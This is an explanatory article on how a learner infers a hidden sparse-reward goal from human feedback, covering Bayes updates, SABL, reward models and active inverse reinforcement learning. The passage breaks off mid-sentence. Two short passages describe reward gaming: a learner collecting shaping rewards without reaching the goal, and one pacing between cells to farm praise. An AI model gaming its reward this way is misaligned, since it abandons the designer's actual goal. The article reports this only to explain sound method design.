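# Inferring a sparse-reward goal from human feedback in a finite Markov decision process

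## How a learner can infer a hidden goal from feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn more of a numerical reward. Normally a designer specifies in advance what earns reward, but sometimes that is not possible. The learner may know how its surroundings respond to its actions but have to infer which outcome a person wants solely from that person's comments on what it does. One family of methods lists the goals the person might have in mind, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every comment.

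### A small world with one reward in it

The standard model of acting in steps is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto describe in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the learner is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a. The learner also receives a reward, which is a single number. The MDP is finite if it has finitely many states, actions and rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy collects the most reward in the long run. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight, so a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹.

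As an example, suppose a learner moves around a grid of three rows and three columns. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. Entering the top right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of 0. A reward function like this, which is zero in all but one or a few states, is called sparse.

Value iteration finds the best policy. It keeps one number v(s) for each state, the discounted reward the learner can expect from there on. All the numbers start at zero, and the method sweeps through the states repeatedly with the update

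vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ vₖ(s′)),

where the sum runs over next states s′. With γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives 1 to the two neighbours of the goal. The second gives 0.9 to the three cells that lie two steps away, the third gives 0.81 to the next two, and the fourth gives 0.729 to the bottom left corner. A fifth sweep changes nothing.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
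| Top | 0.9 | 1 | goal |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The best policy is to move to a neighbour with a higher number, or into the goal if it is adjacent. Moves can tie, as up and right do from the bottom left corner. The book's next chapter, *Dynamic Programming*, derives such updates from the Bellman optimality equation, the condition that the values of a best policy must satisfy. According to the chapter, they require a perfect model of p.

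A learner that has both p and R can solve a problem even when rewards are sparse. Sutton and Barto use value iteration to solve a sparse problem with 99 states, in which a gambler bets dollars on coin flips and earns a reward of 1 only on reaching 100 dollars. The value of each state is the probability of winning from it. Sparse rewards become a problem when the learner lacks R and has to find the rewarding state by accident. Designers often respond by adding intermediate rewards. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a learner may exploit these rewards by collecting them without ever achieving the goal.

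### Candidate tasks

The learner now has every part of the decision process except the reward function. For each cell g that the person might want, there is a reward function R_g that gives a reward of 1 for entering g and 0 for everything else. Each R_g is a candidate task, or hypothesis, and the grid's nine hypotheses form the hypothesis space.

Running value iteration once for each candidate produces nine different policies. If the learner moves up from the centre, that is a best action for the three candidates in the top row and a mistake for the other six, including the centre itself, where the learner should have stayed put. The learner can therefore use each candidate to predict what the person will say about the move, and what the person actually says is evidence for some candidates and against others.

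MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (2014), built a system on this principle for a simulated home. The system's designer supplies templates such as "take object o to room r", with a reward of 1 if the object is in the room and 0 otherwise. With two chairs and three rooms, this template gives six possible tasks, however many positions the robot and the chairs can occupy, so the list of candidate tasks can be far shorter than the list of states. An action counts as correct for a task if it is optimal for that task in the current state, and incorrect otherwise.

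Evaluative feedback marks an action as right or wrong without naming the right one. The person giving it only has to recognise good actions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs someone who can produce them, because it infers a reward function from the behaviour or advice of a person who acts well under that function.

### Bayes' rule in a corridor of five cells

The feedback model gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and true task. It has to allow for errors, because people sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge a move. Let ε be the probability that the person errs. If action a is a best action for task t in state s, the person says "correct" with probability 1 − ε and "incorrect" with probability ε. If it is not, the two probabilities swap. MacGlashan and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and gave silence its own probabilities.

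The learner's belief is the probability Pr(t) that it gives to each candidate after the feedback so far. When a new signal f arrives, Bayes' rule revises it:

Pr(t | s, a, f) = Pr(t) · Pr(f | s, a, t) / Σ Pr(u) · Pr(f | s, a, u),

where the sum runs over all candidates u. One round of acting, hearing the response and updating is a feedback iteration.

In a simple example, the learner starts in cell 3 of a corridor with five cells, numbered from left to right. It can step left, step right or stay. Each cell is equally likely to be the goal, so the learner starts with a belief of 0.2 in each. Here ε is 0.1.

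The learner steps right and the person says "correct". The step was correct if the goal is cell 4 or 5 and incorrect if the goal is cell 1, 2 or 3. The prior belief is the same for every cell, so it cancels, leaving weights of 0.9 each for cells 4 and 5 and 0.1 each for the other three. The weights add up to 2.1, so cells 4 and 5 each now have a probability of 0.9 / 2.1 = 0.429, and the others each have a probability of 0.1 / 2.1 = 0.048.

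From cell 4 the learner steps right again, and this time the person says "incorrect". If the goal is cell 5 the step was right, and the person has erred. If the goal is any other cell, including cell 4 itself, the step was wrong and the signal is what one would expect. The weight of cell 4 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cell 5 has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and cells 1 to 3 have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 each. The total is 1.17, and cell 4 rises to 0.81 / 1.17 = 0.692. Two more signals settle the matter:

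| Signal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Right from 3, "correct" | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Right from 4, "incorrect" | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.692 | 0.077 |
| Left from 5, "correct" | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.743 | 0.009 |
| Stay in 4, "correct" | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.963 | 0.001 |

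The third signal only slightly raises the probability that cell 4 is the goal, because a step left from cell 5 is correct for four of the five candidates. The fourth signal raises it much more, because staying in cell 4 is correct only if cell 4 is the goal.

Identification is the point at which the learner's belief in one candidate passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, this happens at the fourth signal. The learner was first in the goal cell after its first step, but it could not tell then that this was the goal.

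When two candidate goals predict different signals for an action, the person's signal multiplies the ratio of the learner's beliefs in them by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 at ε = 0.1, in favour of the goal that fits. When they predict the same signal, the ratio doesn't change. A single mistaken signal therefore does limited damage, since one correct signal on the same point cancels it. At ε = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the learner gains nothing from the feedback. At ε = 0 the probability of a contradicted goal drops to zero and can never recover, so one mistaken signal would rule out the true goal. A small positive ε prevents this.

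All of this assumes that the person's errors are independent. MacGlashan and colleagues make this assumption explicit by defining the probability of a sequence of signals as the product of the probabilities of the individual signals. If someone misreads the same move in the same way every time, the errors are not independent, and the learner counts one misunderstanding as several pieces of evidence.

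The starting belief can also favor some tasks over others. In the simulated home, the trainer first types a command such as "take the blue chair to the yellow room", and a translation model uses it to set the initial probability of each task. The agent follows the policy for the most likely task and switches when another becomes more likely. One of the researchers, an expert trainer, trained the agent on seven commands. Four needed no correction, though the researchers attribute one of those four successes to luck. The agent then interpreted all five test commands correctly in a new layout, with a purple chair and a blue bag it had not encountered before. This shows that the method can work, but the test used only one trainer and a few commands, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

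*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) reports a test of inference from bad starting beliefs. The learner used people's reactions to infer how three events ranked by reward, considering every possible ranking. Some of the starting beliefs gave the true ranking a low probability. Given enough data, the learner recovered the true ranking in four of six cases. The test used recorded data, and the framework's designers expected different dynamics with a live observer and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

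### If the signal were itself the reward

An older and simpler method counts "correct" as +1 and "incorrect" as −1, and has the learner maximise the total. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes several such systems. In one, by Pilarski and colleagues (2011), the trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as 0. The system learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones from inconsistent feedback.

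In the corridor, a learner that treats praise as reward may never reach the goal. Suppose the goal is cell 5, the episode ends there, and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and nothing for a step away. With γ = 0.9, walking straight from cell 3 to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. A learner that maximises praise will therefore pace. In the Bayesian scheme, praise is only evidence about where the goal is, so the learner gains nothing by collecting it. Comments on single steps are largely about how to reach the goal, whereas Sutton and Barto argue that reward should convey what the designer wants and leave the learner to work out how to achieve it. In their chess example, a program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may capture them and still lose.

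Later methods interpret feedback more carefully. TAMER, by Knox and Stone (2009), fits a function to the person's past feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues group it with systems that treat feedback as reward, but Zhang and colleagues say it treats feedback as value, a rating that already accounts for future behaviour. The second description fits better because TAMER does not add up predicted feedback over future steps. COACH (2017) treats feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner's current policy would do on average. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, still lists these interpretations as open choices for a designer. Zhang and colleagues cite tests with synthetic feedback in which whether such algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback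 meant what the algorithm assumed. The candidate-task method has the same risk. If a person praises a clumsy move because it is better than the last one, the model in the corridor will take the praise to mean that the move was optimal.

A closer relative is Advise (2013), which Zhang and colleagues file under feedback as reward although its central formula is a probability. If the person is right with probability C, and action a in state s has collected Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that a is good there is

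C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

After one "correct" with C = 0.9, this formula gives a probability of 0.9 for stepping right from cell 3. The candidate set gives 0.857, the combined belief in cells 4 and 5, because only two of the five goals favoured that step before the feedback. The formula gives no information about any other cell, but the candidate set does. In cell 4, for example, it gives a probability of 0.429 for staying, 0.429 for continuing right and 0.143 for turning back. Because the learner knows that there is one goal and how the cells connect, it can use feedback on a step from one cell to update its beliefs about what to do in all the others.

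### If the reward function could be almost anything

The method that became famous drops the list of candidates altogether. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A neural network r̂, the reward model, scores each moment of a clip. The modelled probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

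exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) / (exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ over clip 2)),

and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the answers as well as they can. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm meanwhile maximises the predicted reward. The researchers also allow for error, assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Since a random answer between two clips is right half the time, that amounts to an error rate of about 5% on clear-cut pairs, half of what the corridor assumes.

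"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. Its experiments with real people, which also included Atari games, each took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. According to the paper, using human feedback directly as the reward would take too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

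Reward models have since been used well beyond robotics. Kaufmann and colleagues say that learning from human feedback played a decisive role in training large language models. But Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces it with a grade from 0 to K − 1 at the end of each episode.

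A learner can combine comparisons with candidate tasks. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a robot that asks a person for preferences and keeps a probability distribution over where the target square lies. The two families of methods differ more in how much the learner assumes about the reward function than in the form of the question.

### What a short list buys, and what it takes for granted

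The corridor learner's four signals are not directly comparable to the 700 comparisons used for a simulated robot with many joints, because the tasks are so different. But the gap still shows how the number of possible reward functions affects the amount of feedback needed. A network that could represent almost any reward function needs enough data to rule out almost all of them, while the corridor learner has only five to tell apart and can rule out several with one well-chosen signal.

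Bayesian inference also gives the learner a measure of its uncertainty. If the learner assigns a probability of 0.692 to the goal being in cell 4, it can keep testing or stop once the probability reaches a threshold. Lacking such a measure, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They reported that this crude substitute made performance worse in some tasks. The Bayesian probability is reliable only if the feedback model is accurate. If the person errs 30% of the time and the learner assumes 10%, 0.692 is too high.

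The learner needs the transition probabilities p to work out which actions are best for each goal. It also has to plan for every candidate goal. Planning for one goal is feasible even in large MDPs, since Sutton and Barto say this kind of computation can handle millions of states. But a grid of 100 by 100 cells with one candidate per cell needs 10,000 plans, and a single sweep for all of them takes 100 million updates. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that planning for every task becomes intractable as environments grow, and propose sampling the candidates.

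The true task also has to be on the list. Bayes' rule divides by the total over the listed candidates, so the belief adds up to 1 even if none of them is right. Suppose the person in the corridor wants the learner to touch cell 5 and then go back to cell 1. The learner steps right twice and left twice, and the person truthfully says "correct" each time. The belief is then 0.2 for every cell, as it was at the start.

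## A virtual dog trained by reward, punishment and silence

In the corridor, the person commented on every step. Real trainers often say nothing, and what their silence means depends on their habits. Many dog trainers give a treat for a correct action and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog has done well. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), which learns from silence as well as explicit feedback.

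### The probability of saying nothing

SABL's feedback model has two stages. First the trainer judges whether the action was right, and errs with probability ε. Then she decides whether to respond. If she thinks the action was right, she gives a reward with probability 1 − μ⁺ and stays silent with probability μ⁺. If she thinks it was wrong, she punishes with probability 1 − μ⁻ and stays silent with probability μ⁻. The two numbers μ⁺ and μ⁻ are her strategy. Together with ε they give the probability of each signal:

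| Signal | After a right action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Silence has two terms because the trainer may have withheld a reward or withheld a punishment, and the learner cannot tell which.

Suppose the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε = 0.1, withholds reward with probability 0.8 and withholds punishment with probability 0.1. The probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 after a right action and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore about 4.3 times as likely after a right action, so it is evidence that the action was right. If the trainer instead withholds reward with probability 0.1 and punishment with probability 0.8, the two results swap, and silence is equally strong evidence that the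 action was wrong.

The trainer's strategy does not change what reward and punishment mean. The factor 1 − μ⁺ appears in both columns of the reward row and cancels, as 1 − μ⁻ does for punishment, so an explicit signal still changes the odds by a factor of 9, as in the corridor. Silence changes the odds by at most the same factor, which it reaches when the trainer never withholds one of the two signals. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

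Loftin and colleagues first used SABL for a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent's action does not affect what it observes next. People trained a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The learner had no information about which points lay on the same side, so it had to learn the correct direction for each point separately.

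For each point, SABL starts with a probability of 0.25 for each direction. It takes the most probable direction and then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the dog runs up and the trainer from the example stays silent, "up" gets a weight of 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.1825 and the other three directions get 0.25 × 0.17 = 0.0425 each. The probability of "up" rises to 0.1825 / 0.31 = 0.589. A reward would have raised it to 0.75. If the trainer responds to one action several times, SABL counts only the last response, so the trainer can correct a mistake.

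### Inferring the trainer's strategy

SABL requires μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. A designer who does not know them can set them equal, but SABL then learns nothing from silence. Inferring SABL (I-SABL) instead estimates them during training. This is difficult because the estimate depends on how often silence followed right and wrong actions, but silence can help identify the right actions only if μ⁺ and μ⁻ are known.

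Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for such problems, alternates between the two. In I-SABL it works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy, which assigns one direction to each of the 12 points.
2. Assume for the moment that this policy is the one the trainer wants. Every past action then counts as right or wrong. For each pair of values μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1, calculate how probable the trainer's past signals would be. All pairs are equally likely at the outset.
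3. For each pair, take the logarithm of the silence ratio, ln[((1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻) / (εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻)]. Average these logarithms, giving more weight to pairs that fit the past signals better. Call the result b.
4. For each point, pick the direction with the highest score, ln[(1 − ε)/ε] × (rewards − punishments) + b × silences, where the counts cover the times the dog ran that way from that point.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when the policy no longer changes.

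Steps 2 and 3 are the expectation step, and step 4 is the maximisation step. With four directions at each of 12 points, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible policies. I-SABL does not have to search through them because the logarithm turns the probability of the whole history from a product into a sum with a separate part for each point. Step 4 therefore needs only 48 scores, one for each direction at each point.

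Suppose that, for one point, the dog has run up once and got a reward, and has run left three times and got silence. With ε = 0.1, "up" scores ln 9, or about 2.2. If signals at the other points suggest that this trainer ignores mistakes, b might be −1. "Left" then scores −3, below the 0 of the two untried directions. If b is +1, "left" scores 3, more than "up". I-SABL repeats the procedure after every action, starting from a new random policy each time. Expectation-maximisation improves the policy with each round, but it can settle on one that is not the best overall.

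### What happened when people trained the dog

The researchers compared SABL with two algorithms that count reward as +1 and punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. One ignores silence, as TAMER does. The other counts silence as 0, like COBOT, an earlier chat agent that learned from its users. The volunteers were mainly university students and amateur dog trainers. Of the 126 people in the first study, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the right direction for all 12 points in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for the TAMER-like algorithm and 19% for the COBOT-like one. SABL also needed significantly fewer actions to learn all 12.

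SABL's advantage must come from how it handled explicit feedback, because with μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1 it, like the other two algorithms, learned nothing from silence. One difference is that the other two added up all the signals a trainer gave for an action, so several mistaken rewards in a row took longer to undo.

The second study did test inference from silence by comparing I-SABL with SABL. Of 43 people, 26 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned all 12 directions in 50% of the I-SABL sessions and 23% of the SABL sessions. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the directions right. I-SABL did better only later, as expected, because it needs explicit feedback on some actions before it can interpret silence. Both studies included only sessions that the trainer had declared finished, so the percentages leave out people who gave up.

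How much a learner can gain from silence depends on its trainer. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classified 227 sessions from the two studies. In 125 of them the trainer was reward-focused, responding to more than half of the right actions but fewer than half of the wrong ones. In 93 the trainer was balanced, responding explicitly to most actions of both kinds. Only six sessions were punishment-focused, and in three the trainer was mostly silent.

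Many of these volunteers had experience with dogs, and rewarding without punishing is a common way to train dogs. The researchers also ran eight studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the three that varied the agent's appearance, about 86% of sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. Balanced trainers are seldom silent, so I-SABL can offer less benefit with them. The agent's appearance, whether dog, robot, snake or arrow, did not significantly affect the strategy people used.

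Loftin and colleagues could estimate the error rate only from explicit signals. It averaged 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. The model also assumes that a trainer keeps to one strategy, and 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study fitted that assumption. But one participant described rewarding every right move at first and only some of them once the dog had improved. Silence from that participant was therefore evidence of a wrong move early in training, but much weaker evidence later.

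### From single choices to candidate tasks

Like Advise, a learner that keeps a table of separate choices cannot use feedback on one rat position to learn about another, but a goal carries over to new situations. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues give the example of a dog that learns to fetch the newspaper and can then do so wherever its trainer is in the house.

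For sequential tasks, the researchers replaced the table with a list of candidate reward functions and judged each action against each candidate's best policy, as in the corridor. They kept the same three likelihoods.

The test world was a grid of 15 by 15 cells with 48 possible goals and two types of obstacle, which the agent could enter but might have to avoid. Each candidate reward function gave 1 for reaching the goal, −100 for entering a forbidden type of obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The trainer could forbid neither type, either one, or both, so there were 48 × 4 = 192 candidate tasks. Candidates with forbidden obstacles are less sparse than those in the corridor because they also penalise some cells.

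I-SABL no longer needs expectation-maximisation here because it includes only three trainer strategies. μ⁺ and μ⁻ are both 0.1 for a balanced trainer, 0.1 and 0.9 for a reward-focused one, and 0.9 and 0.1 for a punishment-focused one. I-SABL keeps a probability for each of the 576 combinations of task and strategy and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each step. The probability of a task is the sum of the probabilities of its three combinations.

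The first reward changes what silence means. With ε = 0.05 and the three strategies equally likely, silence on the first step has the same probability, 0.367, whether the step was right or wrong. If the trainer rewards the first step, the probability that she is punishment-focused falls from 0.333 to 0.053, because a punishment-focused trainer would rarely give a reward. The other two strategies rise to 0.474 each. Silence on the second step then has a probability of 0.159 if the step was right and 0.462 if it was wrong, so it is evidence that the step was wrong, by a factor of 2.9.

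Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers and recorded how many steps it took before the true task became the most probable one. This is a looser test than identification, since it sets no threshold. The number of explicit signals is in brackets:

| Trainer | SABL, strategy known | I-SABL, strategy inferred | SABL, silence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 46.7 (40.5) | 44.4 (39.1) | same as known |
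| Reward-focused | 65.0 (50.8) | 68.7 (54.1) | 152.8 (71.4) |
| Punishment-focused | 51.3 (11.1) | 76.2 (14.8) | 190.9 (37.4) |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the number of steps for both one-sided trainers. The agent needed few extra steps when it had to infer the trainer's strategy instead of knowing it. The largest gap, 76.2 steps against 51.3, is within the uncertainty of the averages, whose 95% confidence intervals are about ±25 and ±18 steps. With a punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals because the agent made fewer mistakes as it learned and treated the increasingly frequent silence as approval.

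SABL failed in most runs when it assumed the opposite of the trainer's strategy. A reward-focused trainer stays silent after 86% of wrong actions. If the learner assumes she is punishment-focused, each silence multiplies its odds that the action was right by about 6. Her rare punishments cannot make up for this, so the learner grows more confident in its mistakes. A balanced trainer was seldom silent, so a wrong assumption did less harm, raising the average from about 47 steps to about 66.

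These numbers are a best case for the method, because the simulated trainers produced feedback from the same model the learner used, with the same error rate, and the true strategy was always one of the three on the list.

### A typed command as the starting belief

All 192 candidates were equally likely at the start. If the trainer can say what she wants, the learner can begin with a better guess. In the simulated home described earlier, the typed command supplies this starting belief, even though the agent begins with no knowledge of English.

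The system first describes each candidate task in a simple symbolic language. Taking the yellow chair to the red room, for example, becomes a string of symbols for "block in room", "block is yellow" and "room is red". It then uses IBM Model 2, a translation model from the early 1990s, to calculate how likely each string is to produce the typed command. The model stores the probability that each symbol translates into each English word, and the probability that a word in one position corresponds to a symbol in another. If e is the command and m is a string of symbols, the starting belief in task t is proportional to

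Pr(t) · Σ Pr(m | t) · Pr(e | m),

where the sum runs over all the strings that correctly describe t. There are several because a person might identify a chair by its colour, its shape or both.

A command then has the same effect as earlier feedback. At ε = 0.1, a command that makes one task nine times as likely as its rival counts as much as one explicit signal. If the system has misunderstood that command, one signal in the other direction cancels the error. When the session ends, the system pairs the command with every possible string, weights each pair by its final probability, and retrains the translation model on the weighted pairs. The system thus learns what words mean from feedback on the agent's moves. After seven commands, the symbol for a red room produced the word "red" with probability 0.33, and the symbol for the agent being in a room produced "go" with probability 0.51.

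MacGlashan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with punishment as the only explicit signal. They set μ⁺ to 0.7 and μ⁻ to 0.05, which makes silence 5.5 times as likely after a right step as after a wrong one. The agent misinterpreted only the first and third training commands. In the other five sessions the trainer never responded, so the agent learned only from the command and her silence. It then interpreted four of the five test commands correctly and switched to the right task on the fifth after one punishment. As before, the only trainer was one of the researchers.

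Peng and colleagues recruited 30 Mechanical Turk workers, who had passed a test on the interface, to see whether novices could train the dog. The commands were fixed, and the workers could only reward or punish. Each worker trained a dog on three commands and then a new dog on the same three. The dogs learned 90% of the 180 tasks, and 20 of the 30 workers succeeded on all six. The dogs learned "Move to the yellow room" 98% of the time and "Move the blue chair to the purple room" 82% of the time. The study shows that novices can train such an agent, but it had no comparison algorithm, so it doesn't show how much the command or the silence contributed. It also didn't test commands in people's own words.

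The workers also behaved differently from the simulated trainers. In about four out of five training runs, they rewarded no more than half of the right actions and punished no more than half of the wrong ones. The grid experiment had left out this mostly silent strategy because it was rare among the people who trained the rat-chasing dog. In the home, the dog often did the right thing without help. When workers trained the same task more than once and changed their strategy, 71% of the changes were towards giving little feedback of either kind, often after the dog had succeeded. They may have been watching to see whether it had learned. A model with fixed values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ cannot represent a change in strategy.

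### What later work kept and replaced

Later researchers have kept the idea that people use reward and punishment to communicate, but have changed how the learner finds out what the messages mean. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of how people interpret robots' learning, still cites evidence that teachers use rewards as messages rather than reinforcement.

A designer can also agree with the trainer on what silence means, rather than have the algorithm infer it. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. They used the Advise algorithm from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), whose original version learned nothing about the right action from silence. Without instructions about silence, people withheld judgement on 30% of moves on average.

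The researchers then told half of the participants that the agent would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. On one board, agents that learned from the original judgements averaged 462 points. Those that learned from people who believed silence meant criticism averaged 459, and those that learned from people who believed it meant approval averaged 447. Agents with no human judgements averaged 426. On a second board, the averages were 413, 410, 371 and 354, in the same order. Telling people how the agent will interpret silence can therefore make their feedback less useful.

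In *A Need for Speed* (2016), Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues kept the probabilistic treatment of feedback and changed how fast the agent acted to encourage better feedback. In the home experiment, workers had done worst with a dog that took small, fast steps. They had succeeded in 78% of tasks, against 91% to 93% in the other conditions, although the difference was not statistically significant. COACH, by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), dropped the assumption that an action is simply right or wrong, because trainers tend to judge a learner by its current ability. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still endorses that view.

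*Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) presents ABLUF, the closest successor to I-SABL. ABLUF keeps the hidden strategy and expectation-maximisation but assumes that the trainer may also reward actions close to her favourite. She rewards an action d steps away from the favourite with probability c · exp(−d²/2σ²), where c is the probability that she rewards the favourite itself. With σ = 1, an action one step away earns reward 61% as often as the favourite, and an action two steps away 14% as often. Punishment becomes more likely with distance, and silence has the remaining probability. Adding σ as another hidden quantity would make the integrals intractable, so the algorithm alternates between updating the policy with σ fixed and adjusting σ by gradient descent.

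In a study by He and colleagues, 40 students taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed an average of 5.96 steps per situation and I-SABL needed 8.21. Students who set the lamp themselves took 7.85 steps, because they had to try similar levels before they knew which they liked. Brightness suits this model because neighbouring levels look almost the same. The dog's actions in the cornfield have no such scale, since moving up is not almost correct when the dog should move left.

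## Asking about the state that best splits the candidate goals

In the simulated home, the trainer could only comment on the moves the agent made, and the agent learns little from a comment when the move is right for nearly every candidate goal. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) let the learner ask about any state without having to travel there, and an expert names the right action. Since the answers are examples of good behaviour, this is a form of IRL.

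### Choosing the question

For each candidate task h, let h(x, a) be 1 if a is a best action in state x and −1 if it is not. With p(h) for the learner's belief in h, every state gets a score:

W(x) = maxₐ Σ p(h) · h(x, a),

where the sum runs over all candidates. If candidates with a combined belief of s share the most popular action, W is 2s − 1. It equals 1 when all candidates agree and falls as they divide. The basic rule is to ask about the state with the lowest W. Melo and Lopes call the method GBS-IRL, after generalized binary search, which tries to halve a list of possibilities with each yes-or-no question.

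Take the grid of three rows and three columns, with nine equally likely goals and "stay" as a fifth action. Several moves can be equally good there, so suppose that the expert always moves sideways before moving up or down. Each goal then has one best action in every cell. The table gives the number of goals for which each action is best:

| Cell asked about | Left | Right | Up | Down | Stay | W |
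|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Top middle | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Centre | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |

The six cells in the outer columns each score 0.33, and the three in the middle column each score −0.33. The learner should therefore ask about a cell in the middle column. In this example, it asks about the centre.

The learner assumes that the expert names the right action with probability ρ and each wrong action with probability ω. It then applies Bayes' rule, weighting each candidate goal by ρ if the named action is best for that goal and by ω if not. If the expert errs 10% of the time and there are four wrong actions, ρ is 0.9 and ω is 0.025.

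The expert answers "right". The belief in each goal in the right column rises from 0.111 to 0.316, and the belief in each of the other six falls to 0.009. Asking about the centre again would now teach the learner very little, because "right" is the best action there for goals that hold 95% of the belief. If answers were always correct, only the three goals in the right column would remain. "Right" would then be the best action for all three in every cell of the other two columns, so W would be 1 in those cells. In the middle cell of the right column, though, the best action is up for one of the three, down for another and stay for the third. W is lowest in that cell, so the learner asks about it next. If the expert answers "up", the belief in the top right cell rises to 0.943.

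A single question with five possible answers cannot separate nine goals, so any method needs at least two questions.

### The theorem and its conditions

Melo and Lopes proved a bound on the probability that the learner's favourite candidate is still wrong after t questions. With N candidates,

Pr(wrong favourite after t questions) ≤ N · (1 − λ)ᵗ.

It follows that (1/λ) · ln(N/δ) questions are enough to bring this probability down to δ. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. The number of states does not appear directly, although it can affect λ, which measures how much the learner gains from each question:

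λ = κ · min{(1 − c\*)/2, 1/4}.

Here κ depends on the expert's errors and c\* on how well questions can divide the candidates. The theorem requires all of the following:

| Condition | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Complete list | The list of candidates is finite and includes the true task. Any two candidates have different best actions in at least one state. |
| No ties | Every candidate has exactly one best action in every state. |
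| 1-neighborly | A chain of states links any two states, and at each link the best action changes for at most one candidate. States in which every candidate has the same best action as in another state count as one. |
| Overestimated errors | The learner's ω is higher in every state than the true probability of any particular wrong answer. |
| Independent answers | Each answer depends only on the state and the true task, so repeating a question gives fresh evidence. |

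The bound is useful only if c\* is also below 1. For each action, some mixture of states minimises the highest rate at which any candidate favours that action. The largest of these minimised rates is c\*. If one candidate has the same best action everywhere, no mixture helps, so c\* is 1 and λ is zero. The factor N assumes that all candidates start out equally likely. The bound is worse if the true task starts with a low probability.

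The condition on errors is unusual because it rules out a learner with a perfect error model. If ρ\* and ω\* are the true probabilities, κ is the smallest value over all states of

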